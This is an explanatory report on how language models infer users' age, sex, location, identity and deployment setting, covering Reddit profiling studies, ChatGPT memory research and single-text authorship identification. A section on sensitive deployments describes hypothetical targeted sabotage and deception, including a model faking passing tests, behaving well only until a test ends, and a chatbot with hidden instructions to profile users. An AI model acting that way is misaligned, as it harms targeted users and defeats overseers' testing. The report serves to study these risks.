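# How well language models can infer who is using them and where they are deployed

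## What can a language model see of its user and its setting?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model works from text, and sometimes images, and can't see the person typing or the room they are in. But people reveal a lot about themselves in what they write, through things like regional words, trade jargon or an email signature.

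Guessing things about a writer from their writing is an old research problem called author profiling. For years, computer scientists mostly built separate programs for one or two attributes, usually age and gender. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could infer eight attributes with no special training. Since then, organizations have begun using models to read code, email and documents as well as to chat, so the question now includes which organization is using the model as well as who is typing.

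A model's ability to identify its users raises privacy concerns. It also means that the model, or a person who controls it, could give a particular customer worse or less honest work than everyone else gets.

### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. In a plain chat, it has two main parts. The operator, the company that runs the service, writes standing instructions called the system prompt, which the user usually doesn't see. The user's messages come after it. Any other information the model uses is parametric knowledge, which it retains from training.

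In an invented example, Tessa Holroyd is an engineer at Wexmoor Grid, which runs an electricity network in the north of England. She opens a coding agent, a model that can read files and run commands as well as chat, and types: "The meter import keeps falling over since the clocks went back. Can you sort it before I hand over to nights?"

That is her whole request, and it is a tiny part of the prompt. *Explore the context window*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a typical session with its coding agent, Claude Code. The user's request takes 45 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). About 7,850 tokens load before it, including 4,200 for the system prompt, 1,800 for a file of project conventions, 680 for the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, 320 for the user's general preferences, and 280 for a description of the working folder and operating system. Lists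 of available tools and skills make up the rest. The agent then reads four source files, which add 6,900 tokens, and runs the tests, which add 1,200. Much of this never appears on the user's screen. In Holroyd's case, the project file might explain that the import feeds the control room, which she would never think to mention in a bug report.

Chat products can also add background about the user to the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when relevant. The system selects what seems useful for each answer, so the same detail may be in the prompt one day and absent the next.

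Sometimes a model can read the user's identity directly. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that the version of Claude Code they tested put the account's email address into the prompt whenever the user had logged in with an Anthropic account. They also point to personal files and the settings of Git, the program that records who changed which line of code, both of which an agent can open during ordinary work.

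Copies of a model working on the same job can receive quite different information about it. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a helper, which Anthropic calls a subagent, the helper normally gets its own copy of the project file and a short description of the task, but not the earlier conversation or the main agent's saved notes. A helper on Holroyd's bug could therefore get information about the control room without receiving a sentence she wrote. The user's wording can also be lost in long sessions. Anthropic explains that when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, then reloads most of the material from startup. Clues about the organization survive this better than the user's phrasing.

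### What stays out unless someone puts it in

A language model does not necessarily receive everything its company knows about a customer. A service needs the IP address of the user's device to deliver an answer, and the company needs a card number to collect payment, but there is ordinarily no reason to put either in the prompt. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic lists contact details and payment information separately from the inputs people give its models.

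Software can still pass some of this information to the model, usually in a coarser form. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes how Claude may use an IP address to work out a city or region when someone asks for, say, local search results. Users can switch this off, but not the company's separate use of the address to enforce its terms and prevent abuse. That separate use happens outside the model and need not add anything to the prompt.

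Connected apps can indirectly reveal information about the user to the model. When ChatGPT calls an app, the app may receive the user's IP address, device details and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The model can then use whatever the app returns in its answer. If a restaurant app returns six places in Leeds, the model can infer roughly where the user is, even if it never received the IP address.

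An intermediary can also decide how much to pass on. Duck.ai, a chat service run by the search company DuckDuckGo, connects its users to other companies' models. It guesses the user's region from the IP address and shares it, but shares the city only if the user agrees. It does not share the IP address.

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial product inserts into the model's context. LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, an unofficial reconstruction, reports that ChatGPT receives the user's device type, browser, approximate location, time zone and some subscription information at the start of each chat. This is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that account data always stays out of the context.

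Account details visible to a model can also confound experiments. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote anonymous texts. In an early run through Claude Code, the model quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text that the owner had written. A correct answer based on the address is not evidence that the model can recognize prose. The researchers ran nearly all their tests through the programming interface instead, where they controlled the whole prompt.

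### What a model can infer, and from what

Attribute inference means guessing a property of an author, such as age or occupation, from text that does not state it. Staab and colleagues tested whether models could infer age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Author identification means naming the person or account that wrote the text. The deployment context is the organization, purpose and setting in which the model is used. A model could infer that it is deployed at an electricity company without knowing which employee is typing, or recognize a well-known engineer without knowing that the engineer is at home fixing a hobby project.

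A model can learn about its user or setting in three ways. The text may state a fact, as an email signature does, the text may imply it, or the model may have memorized it from its training data. As an example of implication, Staab and colleagues describe someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there use that unusual manoeuvre. It needed general knowledge about traffic but no prior knowledge of the writer. Staab and colleagues therefore separate inference from memorization, the older privacy concern, because memorization can expose only personal data that was in the training text, while inference also works on text written after training.

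The remaining route is recognition, in which the model connects a new piece of writing to a person whose writing, or text about them, was in its training data. The new piece itself need not have been in that data. In practice, models combine the routes. Desai and colleagues removed the signature from a peer review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* and gave the review to Claude Fable 5.2, which correctly named the reviewer. It cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist reading of one economic puzzle, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The self-description is a stated fact and the other two are clues, but the model could get a name from them only if it had learned in training who works in the field.

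Holroyd's session contains all three.

| Detail | Bears on | Route |
|---|---|---|
| "Since the clocks went back", "hand over to nights" | Attributes: probably British, works shifts | Implied |
| Account email with her name and the company's domain | Identity and deployment context | Stated |
| Project file: "this import feeds the control room" | Deployment context | Stated |
| Folders named after substations | Deployment context | Implied |
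| Git history with the names of six engineers | Identity, as a shortlist | Stated, but any of the six could be typing |
| A long design note in the style of a blog she has written for years | Identity | Recognized |
| Her IP address and the company's invoices | Nothing | Absent from the prompt |

Any of these details can mislead. If Holroyd has borrowed a colleague's laptop, the email address identifies the wrong person. People can also plant false details. In their experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code false users by changing the email address, the folder name and the memory file.

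### How researchers score the guesses

Suppose someone builds a classifier to flag sessions at electricity companies and tests it on 1,000 sessions, 100 of which are at such companies.

| | Electricity company | Anywhere else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of cases flagged as positive that really are positive, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here 10%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In the table, more than a third of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%, and that proportion grows as positive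 cases get rarer.

Most classifiers give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. The AUROC (sometimes just AUC) measures performance without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure how many negative cases a particular cut-off would wrongly flag.

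Desai and colleagues' results include an example of each. When they asked whether a person or an AI had written a text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labeled one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written, a false positive rate of 0.01%. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 how familiar it was with various Reddit usernames, its ratings separated the accounts whose comments it could identify from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89. When Fable 5.2 named the author of a recently published text with a stated confidence of at least 25%, its precision was 87%. Only a quarter of its answers were that confident, so someone who acted only on those would correctly identify the author of about 22% of all the texts, which is the recall.

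For open questions like "which city?" or "who wrote this?", researchers usually report accuracy, the share of texts the model got right. Accuracy scores a wrong name the same as "don't know", although the difference matters a lot to anyone who plans to act on the answer.

### Telling users apart and treating them differently

A sensitive deployment is one where bad work or deception could do unusual harm, for example in a government, an AI developer or critical infrastructure. Wexmoor Grid would qualify. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, includes real cases. The US Department of War now has models on its classified networks, and GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users.

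Targeted sabotage means deliberately doing worse or harmful work only for chosen users or organizations. For example, a model might give Holroyd a repair that passes every test but drops meter readings on the coldest nights, while fixing the same bug properly for a bakery. The definition requires intent because a model may also write poor code for an electricity company simply because it saw little such code in training. Targeted deception means misleading chosen users while being honest with others, such as assuring Holroyd that the tests passed when two failed.

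Neither is possible unless something distinguishes the target from everyone else. The model could infer the target's identity from style or content, or a simpler hidden rule could trigger whenever the company's domain name appears in the prompt. The operator could also identify the target without the model's help, since it knows which account it bills and could add a line to the system prompt for that customer alone. Staab and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which a chatbot's system prompt combines a public task with a hidden one. The user sees a friendly travel assistant, while the operator also receives the model's running guesses about who the user is.

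A model could infer a lot about its user or setting without acting on it, so capability (whether it can tell) has to be kept separate from conduct (whether it acts differently). Zhong and colleagues use the term "user awareness" for both making inferences about the user and using them, but they test the two separately. To test capability, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and a professional background and asked what it knew about the user. It recalled specific public achievements for 61–71% of the famous people they tried. To test conduct, they gave models identical tasks under different user identities and compared the answers.

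Evidence about how models behave is the harder kind to get, and it can overstate or understate misconduct. Apollo Research cautions that a model that misbehaves in a contrived test will not necessarily do so in deployment. Zhong and colleagues raise the opposite problem. Many safety tests use made-up people and companies, so they may miss behavior that only a real name triggers, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well until the test ends.

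## How well can a model infer age, sex, place and occupation from what someone writes?

Most recent work on this question builds on a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues, who tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. The profiles held 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016, from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles, recording what they could infer about eight attributes of each author, and rating how certain they were. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, then gave the comments to the models and asked for three guesses per attribute, best guess first.

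GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was nearly always right about sex (98%) and did well on place of birth (93%), relationship status (92%) and current location (86%), even though it had to name the location without a list to pick from. It scored 78% for age, 72% for occupation, 68% for education and 63% for income. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better than the smallest, scoring 66% overall compared with 51%.

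The researchers estimated that using a model costs about a hundredth as much as using human labelers and takes 1/240 of the time. A patient investigator could always have profiled one Reddit user this way, but at this cost and speed someone could profile a whole forum.

The "hook turn" comment shows how such a guess works. A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne uses it at many city-centre junctions to keep waiting cars off the tram tracks. The writer mentioned neither Australia nor trams, but the phrase is common among Melbourne drivers and obscure almost everywhere else, so most people who might complain about a hook turn live there. The writer also "always" gets stuck on "my commute", which makes a tourist unlikely. A comment about waiting to turn right would have suggested little more than a country that drives on the left.

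The 85% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader who had a little more information. The researchers inferred the labels from the same comments, and the writers never confirmed them. Unlike GPT-4, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could look things up in the hardest cases. The figure also excludes any attribute the researchers could not work out. The 520 people had eight attributes each, or 4,160 in total, and the test covered about a quarter of them.

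The team never released the original profiles because they belonged to real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. The researchers created 300 fictional people, had language models play them in Reddit-style discussions, and checked by hand which attributes could be inferred from the resulting 7,823 comments. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models led to the same conclusions as the original data. SynthPAI is useful for comparing methods, but it is a weaker guide to how exposed real people are, because the models were told to write comments that strongly reflected their characters' profiles and had to decide for themselves how, for example, a retired nurse would sound.

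*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on the labels. Khan and colleagues took the Reddit histories of 208 people who had given their age and sex in the tag beside their username, and removed comments that directly disclosed either one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still got 92% of the answers right. An answer about age counted as correct if the person's stated age fell within the range the model gave. So the strong Reddit results do not depend on researchers writing their own labels. Khan and colleagues also built a system that traces each guess back to particular comments. It was less accurate, at 85%, and a typical guess relied on about 3% of a person's comments. Given only those comments, a model recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 8% when given the same number of random comments.

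### What people give away to ChatGPT

Unlike Reddit comments, which people write for others to read, messages to a chatbot are meant to get something done, so they are full of code, homework and half-finished emails. The most detailed evidence on this kind of text comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). Zaman and Garimella recruited 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdworking site. In February 2026, participants donated their complete ChatGPT histories, along with their age, gender and country.

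Of the 1.24 million ChatGPT messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information. A quarter of those messages were about work or education, but only 1.5% were about age and 0.3% about gender. Zaman and Garimella did not test whether a model could infer occupation, but judging by these figures, it often wouldn't have to, because the user has already mentioned it.

To test inference on its own, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, flag any message in which the user declared an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and they removed those messages. This rule would remove "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but keep "How do I pay my loan?" They then gave the remaining messages to the same model and asked it to predict the user's age bracket, gender and country, with a short explanation each time.

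Whether place names were removed is less clear, and this matters for the country score. The filter did not target statements about where someone lives. Zaman and Garimella write in one passage that they removed the names of people, places and organizations, and in another that they detected these names only to count disclosures. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a companion paper on the same donors, describe software that replaced names and locations with placeholders as soon as the files arrived. Such software misses some names and locations, and it would not remove other clues, such as a question in Portuguese or a price in naira. Some of the country guesses probably relied on clues that came close to stating the country directly.

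The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by flagging everybody or only the easiest cases. The gender results are an example, and some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Model answered "female" | Model answered "male" | No usable answer | Total |
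|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

When the model answered "female", it was right for 181 of 237 people, a precision of 76%. It correctly identified 181 of the 360 women, a recall of 50%. Together these give an F1 of 0.61 for women, compared with 0.84 for men. Weighted F1, which averages the two scores in proportion to group size, is 0.76 because two-thirds of the donors were men.

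The language model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country and 0.51 for age. Always answering with the most common group would score 0.26 for country, 0.52 for gender and 0.23 for age. Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier on the donors' vocabulary, style and topics, which scored 0.52 for country, 0.64 for gender and 0.48 for age. The language model did far better than the classifier on country, moderately better on gender and barely better on age, although only the classifier had been trained on these donors.

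Most of the useful information appeared early in each history. From the first 5%, the model scored 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender. By Zaman and Hoque's count, the median donor had sent 427 messages, so 5% is about 21. Age took more text. When the model eventually got someone's age bracket right, it typically needed 70% of the history before its answer settled. Extra text could also reduce accuracy. The share of Brazilians the model placed correctly fell from 94% after a quarter of their history to 81% after all of it.

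In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models about 200 words of a podcast transcript, along with 20 utterances from another speaker, and asked whether the two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. With the cut-off set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, GPT-5 mini was wrong about sex 38% of the time when the samples came from different episodes, compared with 50% for guessing. For age, models did hardly better than guessing. Comparing two speakers is harder than describing one, and software had estimated the ages used as correct answers from the speakers' voices, with human listeners agreeing only 64% of the time. Even so, a couple of hundred words of ordinary talk seems to reveal little about age.

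Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT data with older kinds of record, using the Google and YouTube histories that 212 of the Indian donors had also shared. The table gives the weighted F1 for each source.

| | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
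| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Chat histories seem to reveal about as much about a person as search histories do. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, and searches were the best for gender, religion and income. A search for how to perform a particular prayer can suggest a person's religion in a few words, while the same clue in a chat history may be buried among hundreds of unrelated messages. The gender scores overstate the model's accuracy because 174 of the 212 donors were men. The model correctly identified only 53% of the women from their chats and 61% from their Google searches.

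### Who the model gets wrong

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men (46%), but only 56 of the 697 men for women (8%). More text barely helped, as it correctly identified 46% of the women after reading a quarter of their history and 50% after reading all of it.

The model placed 95% of Indians and 81% of Brazilians in the right country, but only 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. It placed many of the others in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that it did this to about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis. That would be nearly everyone it misplaced from those two countries, about 140 people, but by their own counts it placed only 113 donors from all four countries in the United States or Britain. Its precision for India was 88%, which means it also mistook about 60 people from elsewhere for Indians.

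The country score of 0.86 partly hides these errors. A wrong answer of "United States" lowered the recall for Nigeria or Pakistan, but there was no American score to lower as well, because none of the donors lived in the United States. Plain accuracy was 81%. Many of ChatGPT's users are American, so across all users the same default would often be right, and the Nigerians and Pakistanis it misclassified would be hard to notice.

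The results for age were the most lopsided. The model correctly inferred the age group of 69% of people aged 18–24, 51% of those aged 25–34 and 35% of those aged 35–44, but none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also got all 18 older people in the Indian group wrong, whether it had their chats, searches or viewing history.

Zaman and Garimella analyzed 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model assumed that people who wrote about technical subjects, such as Linux, engineering or finance, were men. It also assumed that people with technical skill were Western, and that people who wrote fluent English without local slang or currency were American. Finally, it associated modern software with youth, so it underestimated the age of older people who asked about 3D modeling.

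This is the same reasoning that located the Melbourne driver, applied to much weaker clues. Suppose that 80% (an invented figure) of the people who ask ChatGPT about Linux are men. A model that always answers "male" will be right about 80% of them but wrong about every woman, and if Linux is the only clue, no other answer would do better. "Hook turn" is a better clue because so few people outside Melbourne would write it.

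Some of the assumptions are also poor. English is an official language in both Nigeria and Pakistan, so writing it fluently is weak evidence that someone lives in the United States. A model that learned mostly from Western text may treat it as strong evidence. Zaman and Garimella think the Brazilians fared better because they wrote in Portuguese, which is hard to mistake for a sign of living in the United States.

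A model with these tendencies would probably mistake Tessa Holroyd, the invented grid engineer, for a man, because her request is about a failing data import and her files are full of code.

A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the 600 explanations would be weak evidence by themselves. But the errors occur where these assumptions would produce them, and an earlier experiment found something similar. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes tests in which users discussed stereotyped topics; in one example, a man talked about clothing design. All the models made assumptions about the user's gender from the topic, even when the user had stated a different gender at the start.

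### What changes when the assistant remembers

The donated-history test gave the model months of messages at once. In ordinary use, a model gets the current conversation plus whatever the product's memory feature adds, which can reveal a lot about the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. Users had asked for only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT saved the rest on its own. Of all 2,050, 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, such as a name or details of someone's economic situation, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said.

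Zaman and Hoque found much the same in 7,051 memories from 766 of the four-country donors. The donors had asked for under 5% of these memories. About two in five of all the memories contained health-related information, mostly an age, gender or occupation that gave context to a health question.

So after a few months, a model may have little left to infer. If a saved note gives the user's age as 52, the failure to recognize anyone over 45 no longer matters. Both collections of memories predate the system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which works in the background to build a picture of the user from many conversations. There are no comparable figures yet for what that system retains.

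Memory also affects what people go on to say. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users over 80 sessions each. Every user had 24 attributes copied from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, took turns as the assistant. The assistant could consult summaries of earlier sessions in only one of the two versions of the experiment. In both versions, the researchers kept the summaries and had the model infer all 24 attributes from them after every fifth session.

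With all four models, the summaries eventually revealed more when the assistant had used its memory, and the gap generally grew over time. Early on, the summaries could reveal less with memory, because users wrote less when the assistant already had the background.

The difference came from the assistant bringing up details it had stored. For example, if Holroyd mentions swapping a shift, the assistant might suggest a recipe for "after your night shift" weeks later. She replies that she only works nights every third week, and the next summary then includes a work pattern she never set out to describe. In the simulations, 38% of replies from assistants with memory brought up a detail from an earlier session. For ten sessions, the researchers edited out every mention of some attributes and left others alone. The model newly inferred 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were removed,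 compared with 96 of every 1,000 that were left alone.

Wrong guesses can become entrenched in the same way. The simulated users often didn't correct a mistaken assumption, so the summary recorded it and the model inferred it again at the next check. In a version where the users tried to keep their attributes private, refusing to discuss health insurance pushed the model's next guess toward "not covered". That made the guess right more often for users without insurance and wrong more often for users who had it. A stereotype could also persist like this, for example if an engineer doesn't correct a coding assistant that assumes she is a man.

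The assistants in this study had no instructions to collect personal information, but an operator could instruct a chatbot to try to get it from users. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. It got 59% of the answers right, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

Language models played nearly all the users in these experiments, so the exact rates may not carry over to people. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants, and the model inferred more new attributes for each of them when memory was on. This gives the simulation some support, but eight people are too few to say how large the effect is.

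### Would newer models do better?

No published test seems to measure how accurately the models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, infer these attributes from real users' prompts. Kaneko and colleagues' main experiment tested its newest models on simulated conversations. *StreamProfileBench* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on social media posts.

The closest evidence on this question comes from a small pilot, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026). Its participants were 15 Japanese people who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. Each asked GPT-5.2 to describe them from their conversations and to separate what they had told it from what it had inferred. They then rated every item from 1 to 6 for correctness. With the slower "Thinking" version, participants rated 72% of the inferences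 5 or 6.

GPT-5.2 offered no inference about place of origin for seven of the 15 people, about gender for six and about age for five. Zaman and Garimella's prompts required Llama to answer, so some of its stereotyped guesses might have been blanks if it had been allowed to leave them. GPT-5.2 did describe everyone's personality, but people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. The 72% figure comes from 15 people marking their own profiles, so it can't be compared with the accuracy figures from the larger studies.

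A current model would probably beat Llama 3.3 70B on the donated histories. When Zaman and Garimella tested candidate models on samples of 100 predictions, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 68% of countries and 38% of age brackets right, while Llama 3.3 70B got 83% and 51%. Kaneko and colleagues likewise found that stronger models recovered more from the same summaries. It is harder to predict whether a better model would be more accurate for the women in technical jobs and the people over 45. It might use subtler clues about them, or it might have learned the same assumptions from similar training text.

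## Can a model name the author of a single text?

Naming a writer is much harder than working out that they are an engineer in the north of England, a description that fits thousands of people. The traditional method compares an unsigned text with writing samples from a short list of suspects. Statisticians in the 1960s used it to work out which of the disputed *Federalist Papers* James Madison had probably written. Desai and colleagues gave each model one text, without samples or a list, and the model had to name the author from among everyone it had learned about.

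The prompt required a best answer even if the model was unsure. The model had to list the features that pointed to a particular person, quote the passages it relied on, and then give a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. It had no web search or other tools, so it could use only the text and what it had learned in training.

### Ruling out simple memorization

If a text appeared in a model's training data with the author's name attached, the model could name the author through memorization alone. Desai and colleagues therefore collected 18,677 texts that were either private or very new.

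Most of the texts were peer reviews, researchers' assessments of each other's papers before publication. The largest set contains 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had been a program co-chair of the conference and ran this part of the study alone, without showing his co-authors the reviews. The AI companies received only the text. Six researchers, including four of the paper's authors, contributed 398 of their own reviews.

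The remaining texts appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments. The researchers removed bylines, biographies and similar giveaways, but kept citations of the author's own work. They left out Reddit comments that contained the account's username or linked to a personal page.

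Opus 5.5 can't have seen any of the new texts in training. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after collection ended. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but that date generally covers only the first and largest stage of training, and later stages can include newer text. The private reviews avoid this problem, and Fable 5.2 did better on them than on the Reddit comments or the stories.

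A model could still have memorized information about the person. Many of the ICML reviewers had published papers and web pages that could have been in its training data.

### How often the models were right

The table shows how often each model named the right author. For papers, any co-author counted.

| | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
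| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Contributed private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| New journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| New papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| New stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

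The ICML result is the most impressive. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time without a list of candidates, while picking at random from the list of 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time. With the conference's public list of reviewers in the prompt, it reached 76% on a sample. The scoring allowed for abbreviated first names and missing middle names; with exact matching, the 55% falls to 50%.

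On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many accounts as Opus 5.5, which is only seven weeks older. The researchers had set Fable 5.2 to reason for longer, but this probably explains little of the gap, because raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely changed its score in a separate test on Reddit comments. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in this comparison, was right less than 8% of the time on every kind of text.

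Some of these averages combine very different rates. The 398 contributed reviews come from only six people. Excluding short summaries of other people's reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers on 66% of their reviews and the other four on 23% of theirs. The figure for journal reviews is low partly because many of them seem to be AI-written, and such text contains much less that identifies the reviewer. Detection software labeled about half of the journal reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for under 4% of those and 39% of the rest.

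The Reddit figure probably overstates how exposed an ordinary Reddit user is. Every comment had at least 200 words, and the comments came from 32 forums that Claude had picked as likely to contain long posts. A correct answer gave only a username, which may not lead to a real person.

### Why some writers are so much easier to name

The 31% average for Reddit combines some people Fable 5.2 nearly always identified with others it almost never did. The table groups the comments by how often each comment's account had posted or commented in the same forum over a year.

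| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 2% in the first row is a single comment. The count covers only one forum, so the comment's author may have been active elsewhere on Reddit.

Fiction follows the same pattern. Desai and colleagues measured writers' popularity by how many ratings they had on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings, half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of those by writers with no Goodreads profile.

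Popularity and activity are rough proxies for how much text by or about someone is in a model's training data. AI companies don't let outsiders search that data, so the researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by people it rated as very familiar.

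These ratings predicted success better than more obvious measures did. On Reddit, posting activity had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for Opus 5.5's ratings. For ICML reviewers, paper and citation counts were poor predictors. A better predictor was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text.

One model's ratings also predicted how well another model would do, as you'd expect if both had learned from much of the same text. Training data could also help explain why results differed between forums. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because this makes models better at coding.

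When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, it was right all five times for 25% of them and wrong all five times for 63%. It was right all five times for 93% of comments from the accounts it rated most familiar, compared with 0.4% for completely unfamiliar accounts.

### Longer texts and more reasoning

The models named authors more often when the texts were longer. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. Each group had only about 30 stories, though, and well-known authors may get to publish longer pieces, which could also explain the difference.

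Longer reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable 5.2 was correct about 90% of the time at every reasoning setting for accounts it rated very familiar. For those it rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. That group had 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 improved similarly, from 11% to 34%.

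The same thing happens when models try to recall obscure facts. Working through related facts can help a model recall one it has learned. If the model never learned anything about a writer, it has nothing to recall, and Fable 5.2 named no unfamiliar accounts until the highest setting, where it named about 8%.

### Kelsey Piper's test and the people who couldn't repeat it

Months before these experiments, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from her writing. She described her tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026. Given 125 words of her unpublished column about a foreign television comedy, Opus 4.7 named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other well-known commentators. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words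 of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

Piper had no saved preferences and used a private mode. To make sure that her account wasn't revealing her identity, she also ran the tests through the programming interface and had a friend repeat them on his computer. One reader who tried to repeat her result kept getting the wrong names, then realized that most of them came from a list of favorite writers in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

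Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel.

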